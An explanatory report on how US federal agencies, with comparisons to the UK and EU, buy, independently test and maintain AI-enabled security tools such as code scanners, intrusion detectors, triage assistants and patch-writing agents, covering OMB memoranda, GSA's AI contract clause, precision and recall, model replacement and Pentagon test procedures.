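# How governments buy, independently verify and maintain AI-enabled security tools

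## What is being bought, checked and maintained

An AI-enabled security tool uses a machine-learning model to find, rank, block or repair security problems in software and networks. Governments have bought security software for decades, and some of it has contained machine learning for nearly as long. The newer tools rely on generative models, the kind behind chatbots, which can read source code, summarize a suspicious login and draft a repair. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI of all kinds between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

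Procedures for buying and testing software were developed for products that behave the same way every time and change when the seller releases a numbered version. A tool that uses a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Its seller often rents the model from another company and may switch models within months. An agency therefore has to know exactly what it tested and whether it is still running the same thing.

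### Four kinds of tool

Code scanners read a program's source code and report flaws in it. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, offers one that looks for passwords programmers have left in their code. A conventional scanner matches known formats, which works for an access key that always has the same prefix and length but fails for a password like "Biscuit2019", which follows no known format. GitHub's newer scanner passes the text to a model instructed to find such strings, according to the company's *What is an Application Card?*

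Intrusion and malware detectors examine network traffic or files. Suppose a payroll server has exchanged data with the same two machines for years, and one night it starts sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. Although no rule forbids that address, a detector with a statistical model of the server's normal traffic raises an alarm, and some detectors also cut the connection.

Alert-triage assistants sort the alarms that other products raise. A large organization can receive thousands of these alarms a day. An assistant might group forty alarms from one laptop, fetch the login records, write a short summary and put the case at the top of an analyst's queue. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists traffic analysis and the rapid reading of large amounts of network information among defenders' uses of AI.

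Patch-writing agents write fixes for the flaws that scanners report. For example, a scanner might report that a web form puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the company's agent then searches the surrounding code, writes a fix and runs the scanner again. It repeats these steps until it can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that awaits approval.

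Mistakes by these tools have very different consequences. A false alarm from a scanner wastes a few hours of a programmer's time. A detector with permission to block can take a working service offline, and if a triage assistant ranks a real intrusion last, nobody may ever read about it. A bad patch can leave the flaw in place while everyone believes it is gone, or add a new one.

### The parts of a tool

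GitHub has documented one product, Copilot Autofix, in enough detail to identify its parts. The process starts with CodeQL, a scanner that uses fixed rules and no language model. When CodeQL raises an alert, GitHub's software assembles a prompt from the alert, short pieces of code around each place the alert mentions, roughly the first ten lines of every file involved, and the help text for the rule. A large language model returns altered code and an explanation. The software discards suggestions that fail internal tests, and a developer decides whether to accept the rest. GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) reports that a much simpler system would have been enough for a demonstration, but real code needed careful prompts and software to correct the model's answers.

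| Part | In Copilot Autofix | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large language model from OpenAI | GitHub, by choosing another model; OpenAI, by altering or retiring it |
| Surrounding software | CodeQL, the code that selects what the model sees, the filters on its answers | GitHub |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions to the model; switches that turn the feature on or off | GitHub; the customer's administrators for the switches |
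| Connected data | The customer's source code and its alerts | The customer |
| Human reviewers | Developers who accept, edit or reject each fix | The customer |

The customer fully controls only the items in the last two rows. The model in the top row has already changed at least once under the same product name. GitHub's *About Copilot Autofix for code scanning* lists GPT-5.1 as the base model, and a later GitHub page lists GPT-5.3-Codex.

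Changes lower down the table can matter as much. The best record of this comes from Claude Code, a coding assistant that is not a security product but has the same kinds of components. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, by the AI company Anthropic, traces a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered a default setting for how long the model reasons, to shorten waits. On March 26, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to make answers shorter. A wider evaluation later showed that this line reduced performance by 3%.

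None of this affected the programming interface that other companies use to call Anthropic's models. A buyer who tested the model directly would have found nothing wrong, and a buyer who tested the finished assistant in February would have had an out-of-date result by the second week of March. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human review, automated review and several layers of testing, and the company credits users' reports for the diagnosis.

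The customer's own scanning rules and reviewers can also affect the result. GitHub's patch agent checks its work by running a standard set of CodeQL rules, so if an agency writes its own rules, the agent cannot confirm that it has fixed the alerts they raise. Copilot Autofix gives a developer one suggestion to read and apply by hand, whereas the agent delivers a finished pull request. GitHub warns of overreliance, meaning that people accept wrong output because the mistakes are hard to spot. A test with attentive reviewers may not predict much about how a team will perform when it has to review 30 patches a day.

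### The stages of a purchase

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the sequence for most US civilian agencies. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature.

An agency begins a purchase by setting out a requirement. It brings together people from acquisition, cybersecurity, privacy, law and other fields as needed to list the likely risks and make a first judgment on whether the use is "high-impact". AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as critical infrastructure or public safety. A detector that can cut traffic to a dam's control system would plausibly qualify, while a code scanner whose findings a programmer reviews might not.

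During market research, the agency looks at what sellers offer and, where feasible, asks for demonstrations in conditions similar to those on its own networks. It then publishes a solicitation, the formal invitation to bid. OMB encourages agencies to specify outcomes instead of designs, so a solicitation for a scanner could state what share of known flaws the product must find in code like the agency's.

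In the next stage, selection and award, agencies must test the competing products "to the greatest extent practicable", and OMB suggests that they consider building a test environment on government systems. The contract must give the agency the right to keep testing after award, with data that the agency has chosen, that resembles real use and that the vendor should not be able to see. The General Services Administration's new clause for large language models, in force since 19 October 2026, adds further terms at this stage.

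After delivery, a buyer normally runs an acceptance test to decide whether the product meets the contract. OMB's sequence has no stage by that name. Such a test also fits poorly with a tool that runs on the seller's servers, because the buyer essentially receives a login and the seller can change the tool a week later.

Before deployment, the tool also needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running it. This judgment is separate from the acceptance test, so an official may reasonably authorize a scanner that misses half the flaws in the code, provided it leaks nothing and endangers nothing. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) makes this separation explicit and leaves performance expectations to other documents. The guide divides an AI system into the model and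 the infrastructure layer that hosts it. The infrastructure goes through full authorization, while the model gets its own cybersecurity assessment, and the evidence goes in the same file. If administrators fix a serious weakness in the infrastructure or the application, the AI team has to retest the model because the fix may have affected it.

Once the tool is in operation, the agency monitors its performance. OMB gives quarterly and biannual evaluation as examples. Both intervals are longer than the Claude Code episode, in which Anthropic introduced and reversed all three changes within 47 days. An agency that tested at the end of February and again at the end of May would have missed all three.

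The last stage is retiring the tool. OMB advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using it, such as rising costs or falling performance, and to recover their data in a usable form at closeout.

### IV&V and sustainment

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is checking by a party separate from the developer. NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses the common shorthand that verification checks whether the developer is building the product right, and validation checks whether it is the right product. For a code scanner, verification would check that it handles the programming languages in the contract and finds the promised share of flaws. Validation would check whether the agency's programmers end up with safer code, given the time they have. A scanner would pass verification but fail validation if it gave a team of three so many accurate but trivial findings that they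 couldn't keep up.

IEEE (2025), the engineering society that publishes the main standard on the subject, makes the same distinction. The federal glossary entry, NIST's *independent verification & validation (IV&V)*, nearly reverses it. It defines "verify" as confirming that the requirements are correctly defined, and "validate" as confirming that the system implements them. A contract that only requires IV&V could be read either way, so it should specify the checks.

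The argument for using a separate party is that engineers find it hard to look for their own mistakes. NASA reports in its software handbook that problems surfaced well into operations even on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, despite the agency's best developers. NASA's reviewers work alongside a project throughout development, but a government usually buys a commercial tool after development has ended. Its IV&V therefore has to concentrate on the tests before award, at acceptance and before authorization, and resume whenever the tool changes.

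Sustainment is everything needed to keep a fielded product working, secure and supported until its owner retires it. The word comes from military logistics. *Sustainment*, by the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff (DAU), lists inventory, warehousing and depot maintenance among its functions. MITRE's *Operations and Support (O&S) Phase* places the start of this work at the first system's deployment. Sustainment therefore belongs to the operating stage, though the agency has to secure the means for it in the contract. An AI tool has no parts that wear out, but another company can withdraw its base model. OMB asks agencies to ensure that the components needed to run a system stay available for as long as the agencies need them.

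### Precision, recall and answers that vary

Precision and recall measure how well a tool finds problems. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real problems that it reports. Suppose examiners place 20 flaws in a test program that has no others, and a scanner reports 40 findings, of which 15 are real. Its recall is 75% (15 of 20) and its precision is 37.5% (15 of 40), so a programmer who works through the list will spend most of the time on false alarms.

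Precision is easier to measure than recall in daily use, because people can check the findings the tool reports. Measuring recall requires knowing which flaws the tool missed, and nobody knows that on a live network. Examiners therefore use seeded flaws, which they plant so that they know what the tool should find. Recall also depends on the software around the model. For example, GitHub's password detector skips some findings in files whose path contains "test", "mock" or "spec", and a better model would not change that rule.

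Neither measure suits a patch very well. GitHub merges each suggested fix unedited and then checks whether the alert has gone, whether new alerts or syntax errors have appeared, and whether any of the program's existing tests give a different result. It does this on more than 2,300 alerts from public projects, all in code that already has tests. Many agencies run old software with few tests, where a patch could break something without any check detecting it.

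Some AI tools are non-deterministic, meaning that identical input can produce different results. GitHub acknowledges that Copilot Autofix, given the same alert and the same code, may suggest one fix, a different fix or none. A malware classifier with fixed parameters, by contrast, will normally give the same file the same score each time. When a tool's output varies, a single test run shows only a sample of what the tool can do. The scanner that found 15 of 20 flaws may find a different 15 tomorrow. Variation also makes real deterioration harder to detect. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback.

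### Signature updates and model replacements

Updates are not new in security software. An old antivirus product held a list of signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files, and its maker sent out new ones every day. Adding signatures leaves the existing ones unchanged, so the product still catches the viruses it caught before. A faulty signature can do serious damage, such as by flagging a file that the operating system needs, but the fault is confined to that signature. The maker can test new signatures against a collection of harmless files before release and withdraw a bad one afterwards.

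Replacing a base model has no such boundary, because every answer the tool gives depends on the model. No list exists of what the old model could recognize, so there is no guarantee that the new one will recognize the same things. The new model may well be better. When Anthropic went back to the faulty update in Claude Code and supplied the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This is a single case, which Anthropic examined because it already knew about the bug, but it shows that two models in the same reviewing tool can differ on an important flaw.

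Sellers test a new model before they switch to it. GitHub, for example, requires it to match or beat the current model's baseline on measures such as the share of tasks completed. But an average can stay the same while the tool gets better at some tasks and worse at others. An agency with a large stock of old C code cares more about how the tool handles the flaws in that code than about the average.

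The buyer must decide what to test before it awards the contract, and what to test again when the model, the software around it, a prompt or a setting changes afterwards.

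## What purchasing rules and contracts require

US federal rules call for testing an AI tool before and after purchase but set no minimum score. Three White House memorandums and one contract clause contain most of these rules, and the contracting officer, who signs the contract for the government, has to supply the rest.

### The White House memorandums

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies have advertised since the end of September 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date. It exempts common commercial products. To decide whether a product qualifies, agencies consider whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A code-hosting service that includes an AI password detector would probably be exempt, but a product whose main purpose is finding flaws with a model would not.

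OMB mixes duties with advice at nearly every stage of a purchase:

| Stage | What agencies must do | What OMB only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | List foreseeable uses and risks; judge, where practicable, whether a use is high-impact | |
| Market research | | See demonstrations in realistic conditions; describe the outcome wanted, not the design |
| Solicitation | Disclose a likely high-impact use, when practicable; include terms on data and intellectual property | Ask for protection against dependence on one seller |
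| Selection and award | Test the competing products as far as practicable; secure access for later tests; bar sellers from training public or commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | Build a government test environment; make new versions meet a performance standard, or return to the old version |
| Operation | Obtain an authorization to operate; oversee performance | Check periodically whether the tool is worth its cost; decide in advance when to stop using it |
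| Closeout | | Agree on a plan for transferring data |

Only items in the right-hand column would hold a seller to a particular score. An agency can carry out every duty in the left-hand column and still sign a contract that sets no figure for how many flaws a scanner must find.

The testing duties are stricter about who controls the evidence. An agency may let the seller run a test, but it must oversee the test closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. If a tool's answers vary between runs, that means keeping the settings and output of every run. The contract also can't stop an agency from sharing the results internally.

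OMB recommends a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out what the agency will measure after it awards the contract. It also suggests tying payment to those measurements, but warns agencies to check that the measurements match what they want. For example, a bonus for each flaw reported would reward a vendor whose scanner overwhelms programmers with trivial findings.

A companion memorandum of the same day, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, whether bought or built. For high-impact uses, OMB requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop the use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must test even when they can't see inside the model, as is usually the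 case when a tool runs on a rented model. They can do this by, for instance, sending the model queries and studying the answers.

Whether a security tool is high-impact depends on where an agency uses it and what the agency lets it do. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as dams, power grids and water systems, so a detector that can isolate a pump controller at a water plant would probably qualify. A detector that only sends an analyst alarms about an office network probably would not. Triage assistants are harder to classify. If an assistant closes low-ranked alerts and nobody looks at them again, its ranking is the main basis for ignoring an intrusion, even though a human is nominally in charge. Most code scanners fall outside the category, so their buyers are left with M-25-22, which repeatedly qualifies its requirements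 with "where practicable".

OMB issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Contracts for large language models must now require ideological neutrality and truthful answers to factual questions. Sellers must also supply basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's limits. These documents may help a security buyer, but the neutrality and truthfulness requirements offer little recourse if a scanner overlooks a flaw.

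### Three versions of the GSA AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial products. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the largest of these, the Federal Supply Schedule, among the contracts GSA intended its AI clause to cover.

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in March 2026. It covered every contract for AI capabilities, prohibited foreign AI components, and barred a system from refusing a task because of its maker's own policies. The last term could have mattered to security buyers, since a model may refuse to write the attack code that proves a flaw is real.

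GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on June 17, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several changes, including an exception for trade secrets and a requirement that GSA give a written warning and a chance to fix the problem before it could terminate for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license for the government and a risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but asked GSA to phase the clause in.

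GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI acquisition clause over the summer, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It then issued the clause as a class deviation, an official departure from its own regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, have had to use it since October 19, and may add it to existing contracts.

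| Term | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with two exceptions | Purchases of language models, or of products in which one is a material feature, that handle government data |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | Contractor must ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy |
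| Suppliers | Contractor answers for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" at due diligence |
| Notice of a breach | None, apart from security incidents | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material violation |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left blank for the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

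Between March and June, GSA narrowed the clause's scope but made the accuracy duty stricter. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no existing language model can guarantee truthful output. It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, and in October GSA adopted a very similar requirement.

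### Which security tools and suppliers the clause covers

The October text covers a scanner that sends an agency's source code to a large language model. It also covers patch-writing agents, because the list of covered products in Wiley (2026), *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, includes agentic systems. The clause does not cover a malware classifier that uses an ordinary statistical model, even though that is an AI-enabled security tool and OMB's memorandum may cover it. Whether the clause covers conventional scanners with an optional AI feature will be disputed, because somebody has to decide whether the feature is "material". The Coalition had raised a similar problem in August, when it asked whether the June exception for common commercial products applied to business software with a built-in AI assistant.

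The clause does not apply to a contract when the contractor uses a language model only on its internal systems. For example, an agency might hire a firm to look for weaknesses in its payroll software, and the firm might run the code through its own AI scanner and deliver a written report. The agency's source code would then have passed through a language model, apparently without the clause's protection. A contracting officer can extend the clause to such tools by identifying them in the contract, but must anticipate their use.

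The drafts' requirements for companies further up the supply chain caused the most trouble. In June, GSA proposed that contractors pass duties on to four kinds of supplier, from the model's developer to the company that hosts it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that some of those companies might not be party to the government's contract. The software industry group BSA said contractors have no means to "flow up" requirements to model developers. The Coalition said the big model providers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't sign separate compliance statements for each customer's contract.

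Chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should apply to whoever handles the data. GSA largely accepted this, and the October duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A company that hosts a model therefore takes on duties when a scanner sends code to it. If the agency instead downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, the developer apparently takes on no duties because it never handles the data.

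Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data along with the model. This exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish only the finished parameters. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main complaints that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia made about the June draft. The October text only partly addresses this complaint, because many of the models an agency could run on an isolated network are open-weight.

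### What the agency can test and see

The clause takes precedence over a seller's conflicting terms, including terms a customer accepts by clicking a box or using a website. This helps testers because some software licenses forbid customers to publish benchmark results. But the clause cannot change the separate agreement between a scanner's seller and the company that supplies its base model. The Coalition complained that a contractor could be in breach over matters it had no power to change, and asked for protection whenever a model provider refused to cooperate.

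GSA's March draft had the fullest statement of the government's testing rights. An agency could run automated tests at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor had to provide the interfaces. That wording would cover the whole product, including its prompts and filters. In the October passages that Will quotes, the right is to assess "the LLM" for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include recall. An order for a scanner should still state that the right extends to the whole product, so that nobody can argue that it covers only the model.

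When a test runs on the seller's servers, the test code has to pass through them, but OMB wants that code kept from the vendor. The March draft addressed this by classifying benchmarks as government data. The contractor could not train models on them, and its staff could look at them only when strictly necessary, with each occasion logged. The October text still restricts access, but it allows hosting, support, security and maintenance companies to see government data as far as the work requires.

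The same data rules protect the tool's findings, which is probably their greatest value for a security tool, because a list of unrepaired flaws in an agency's software would be very useful to an attacker. In October, GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal, individually or together, how the government works. For example, a log showing that an agency had scanned its border-control software forty times in a week would reveal the agency's concern about that software, even though the log contains no source code. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed in July.

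These protections can make it harder for sellers to improve their tools. The drafts barred contractors from improving their products with feedback that contained government data, and the Coalition warned that a contractor might be unable to use what it learned about a defect to repair its commercial product. If an agency's programmers mark 300 scanner findings as false alarms, for example, the seller could use those corrections to make the scanner more accurate, but the corrections may quote the agency's code.

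Agents need an additional kind of record. The March draft required a system that reasoned in steps or took actions to summarize them, including the decision points, the sources it retrieved, and which model handled the work and why. For a patch-writing agent, this summary would show a reviewer which files the agent read before it changed one, and a tester whether a different model had begun answering. The Coalition objected in August that companies building on someone else's model cannot compel its developer to disclose this much. But the seller's own software can log much of this information, including the files it sent and the model it called. An agency buying an agent should require those records in its order.

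Documents are weaker evidence. Both drafts entitled the government to "existing commercial documentation", including known limitations and performance metrics, but a seller that has never measured its scanner's recall has no recall figures to provide.

### What the agency can enforce

"Reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" both describe how hard a seller must try. Suppose a scanner finds 40 of 100 seeded flaws. If the seller promised it would find 65, the test result proves a breach. If the seller promised only reasonable efforts at accuracy, the agency has to show that the seller did not try hard enough, and the seller holds most of the evidence. A seller that adjusted its prompts and ran sensible tests could deliver a poor scanner without breaking its promise.

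The difference between the two phrases is also uncertain, because American courts have not agreed on whether "best efforts" demands more, or how much more. Will presents "best efforts" as a stronger duty than the "due diligence" of the June draft. Read literally, it could be weaker, since a contractor that once had to be diligent about its suppliers now has to try to be.

GSA's 72-hour rule works similarly. The Coalition had complained that a duty to report "any known non-adherence" would overwhelm contracting officers with notices about late paperwork, and GSA limited the duty to material violations. Sending source code to an unapproved server is surely material. But the contractor first judges whether a violation is material, so the agency may never hear about a case the contractor considers minor. The October text also includes a seven-day notice of changes that make a model worse, and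 the March draft promised early access to a successor model.

The government can suspend use of the model at any time, without waiting for a performance problem. This is practical for a code scanner, because programmers can work without it for a month. But switching off an intrusion detector leaves a network unmonitored unless the agency has a fallback ready, so the power to suspend is much less useful to an agency that lacks one.

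Decommissioning costs are the expense of taking the system out of service. Both drafts made the contractor pay them only if the government ended the contract over the "unbiased AI principles", the executive order's rules on truthfulness and neutrality. Failing to find security flaws would not have been enough. The October text caps the contractor's share at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 and the agency would pay anything above that. The Coalition had asked for a standard cap because sellers could not price the risk if each contracting officer set the amount separately.

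Most of the worries that remained in October had little to do with security testing. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomes the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and calls the requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that nobody can say exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the new text much less harmful, but thinks officials still have some room to use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks several terms could still keep technology companies from selling to the government.

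### Terms for a code scanner

None of these rules sets a required precision or recall. OMB leaves the figures to agencies, and neither GSA's March draft nor the October sentence on reasonable efforts includes a figure for accuracy. This is reasonable, because a percentage that suited a scanner for modern web applications would make no sense for a chatbot or for forty-year-old payroll code. The contracting officer therefore has to write the standard, with help from people who know the agency's software.

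The government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long included a warranty that a product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. This warranty would help the buyer much more if a scanner found almost no flaws than if it found 45% of them, because the two sides could argue for months about whether a scanner with a 45% detection rate was fit for that purpose.

A usable set of terms might read as follows, with figures that are only examples:

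1. The scanner consists of the base model, scanning rules, prompts and settings in the attached list.
2. The agency will test the scanner on 100 seeded flaws in code that resembles its own. The seller may not see this code beforehand, or keep it afterwards.
3. The scanner must find at least 65 of the seeded flaws, including at least half of those in each programming language. At least half of its reported findings must be real.
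4. A finding counts as real if it names the right kind of flaw in the right function. Duplicates count once. A genuine flaw that the examiners did not plant counts towards precision but not recall.
5. The agency will run the test five times with the same settings, and the average scores must meet these marks.
6. If the scanner fails, the seller has 30 days to improve it before a second test with different flaws. If it fails again, the agency may cancel and recover what it has paid.
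7. The agency may repeat the test every quarter by automated means, at no extra charge. While the scanner is below the marks, the fee falls by 20%.
8. The seller will keep a record for one year of the model and settings behind every scan.

The third term needs both scores, the share of flaws found and precision, because a scanner can score perfectly on one and still be of little use. A scanner that flagged every function in a program would find all 100 flaws but be useless. One that reported only a single flaw it was certain of would have perfect precision but miss the other 99.

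Definitions like those in the fourth term can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose the scanner reports 140 findings, of which 68 match seeded flaws, 4 are real flaws that nobody planted, and 68 are false alarms. The scanner passes with a precision of 51% (72 of 140) if the four unplanted flaws count as correct findings, but fails with 49% (68 of 140) if they don't. If the contract doesn't specify how to count them, the seller and the agency will discover that they disagree only when money depends on the answer.

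During market research, an agency can find out what scores are realistic by testing several products on the same small set of flaws. If the best product finds 50 of them, a requirement to find 90 will attract no honest bids.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law comes closer to requiring a performance figure. Under the Procurement Act 2023, an authority that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must normally set and publish at least three key performance indicators. It must then assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the outcome, which makes the score harder to ignore. But the authority chooses the indicators, so a buyer of a scanner could pick helpline response times and leave out recall. Many security tools also cost far less than £5 million. The government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) are advisory and resemble OMB's approach: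 buyers should describe the problem they want solved and plan for testing and support over the product's whole life.

The European Union puts more of the duty on the maker. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The detector at the water plant would probably be high-impact in the United States, but it might not count as high-risk in the EU if its only purpose was to stop intruders. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

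European public buyers can use voluntary model clauses, which a network supported by the Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems, which would suit most code scanners. Both versions leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer also has to write its own acceptance test.

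## Who can verify independently, and by what procedure

An agency can write a precise acceptance test into its contract and still depend on the seller to run it. How much to trust the score depends on who chose the test cases, who ran the tool and who paid for the testing.

### Three kinds of independence

The engineering standard IEEE 1012, issued in 2016 as *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation*, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the product and form their own view of what it should do and how to test it. Managerial independence means that a separate organization decides what to examine and when, and reports its findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget, so it cannot end an inquiry by cutting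 off funding. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide based on the standard's 2012 edition, requires all three "both in reality and perceptions".

NASA's IV&V program is the usual working model. NASA's software handbook names the same three kinds of independence. According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, the program's director reports directly to the agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, while Goddard Space Flight Center provides administrative support. A project manager who is behind schedule therefore has no authority to stop the review. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires IV&V for projects in the top category and for second-category projects whose payloads fall in the two strictest risk classes. Senior officials can add others. Projects need central approval to relax the requirements, partly because NASA expects that a narrower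 scope could compromise the reviewers' independence.

The program is less secure financially. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting its funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, Beard reported in the Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper. Reviewers who are independent of the developer can still lose their government funding. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a related pattern. It calls for more checking when errors would have serious consequences, software changes are large and deadlines are tight, but reports that deadlines and budgets can push managers to do less. An agency is in much the same position when a supplier replaces its model at short notice.

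AI tools make all three kinds of independence harder to maintain. Suppose a company builds a code scanner on a rented model and offers it to a tax agency. If only the company can run the scanner, the agency's testers can send in code and read the findings, but they cannot see which model produced them or how many attempts it took. The company could use a larger model for the test than its customers normally get, and the testers, who rely on the company for their evidence, would have no direct way to tell. Controlling access to the scanner also weakens managerial independence, because the company can decide when testing starts and how many scans it allows.

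A company that writes the test for its own tool can get a flattering result without cheating. Engineers who have spent a year tuning a scanner on web applications will tend to choose web flaws as test cases, but a tax agency's old payroll code may contain quite different flaws.

The financial problem is most obvious when the seller pays the tester, since a laboratory that fails a client's product may lose that client's future work. It can also arise when the agency pays. If the seller charges for every scan, running a large test five times costs five times as much as running it once, so the seller's prices limit how thorough the test can be.

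### The Pentagon's test procedure

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives the most detailed official procedure. Developmental testing takes place while a system is being built, to find out what it can do and what needs fixing. The department wrote the guidebook largely for weapons and sensors, but much of it also applies to an intrusion detector or a code scanner.

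Testers first identify what kind of AI they have. If people wrote the rules that govern a program's behavior, the department considers it "just software" and recommends ordinary tests. Programs that learn from examples need additional methods. The department describes testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and promises more guidance in later editions. GitHub's patch-writing product combines conventional software, the CodeQL scanner, with a generative model that writes the fixes and for which test methods are least settled.

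Next, testers measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the average, they can spread test cases across the expected conditions and estimate how the system behaves between them. This works well for aircraft, whose behavior changes smoothly except under conditions that physics predicts, such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a learned model will suddenly fail, and the failures may be scattered throughout its normal range. For example, a detector that catches an intruder copying one gigabyte an hour, and also one copying ten, might still miss one copying five.

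The department recommends looking for the worst cases with a search in which each result determines the next test. A tester could start with an attack that the detector catches, then keep making small changes to the file names or timing until the detector misses it. The department warns that standard statistical designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

Testers then list the hazards of the particular mission, measure how often and how badly the system fails, and report the results to the people who must weigh risk against benefit. They also check that operators can recognize unwanted behavior and switch the system off.

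Runtime assurance can limit the damage from failures by pairing a learned model with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between them while the system runs. It might switch to the alternative when an input is unlike anything in the training data, or when a tiny change in the input would alter the answer. For an intrusion detector, the alternative could be a set of fixed rules.

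This kind of fallback gives testers more to verify: that the module detects a problem, that it switches in time, that the alternative can do the job, and that the parts don't interfere with one another. If the alternative is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue and attention, because an analyst who has had nothing to do for six months may not take over smoothly in the middle of the night.

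Testers also compare the developer's measure of success with what users need. The department's example is a chemical-agent detector whose contractor earns incentives when the detector catches attacks. Training would penalize every missed attack, so the detector would raise more false alarms, possibly so many that soldiers could no longer use it. A standard score that combines missed attacks and false alarms may not solve the problem, because commanders may care much more about one than the other.

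The department also wants testers to examine the data. Verification checks that the examples are correctly labeled, sufficient in number and free of tampering, and validation checks that they represent the intended mission. For the trained model, verification checks that it performs well on data it has not seen, and validation checks that it is adequate for its users. The data and the model then go through accreditation, which is formal approval for use. Each military service or other branch of the department decides who can grant this approval, and may or may not choose the testers. The data checks are hard to apply to commercial products. A government program can require its contractor to hand over training data, but the buyer of a scanner built on a rented model will usually have to rely on its own test data.

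Officials use the results when deciding whether to use AI at all, whether to start full development and whether to begin production. Before full-rate production, they also review operational tests, in which typical military users try the system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual in December 2024 that extends this kind of testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

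For major weapons programs, federal law bars the contractor's employees from operational tests except in roles they would also have once the system is in use. Most security tools are too small for this law to cover, but their suppliers can also be hard to exclude from testing, because a realistic test has to include the supplier if the supplier will run the model in service.

A program office may not find all this guidance when it needs it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that the policies support AI testing in outline but give little or no guidance on how to trace a model's history, when to retrain it or what to do as its performance declines. Supplementary documents fill some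 gaps, but each office has to find and interpret them. Their list of 20 documents that a program might have to consult omits the February 2025 guidebook.

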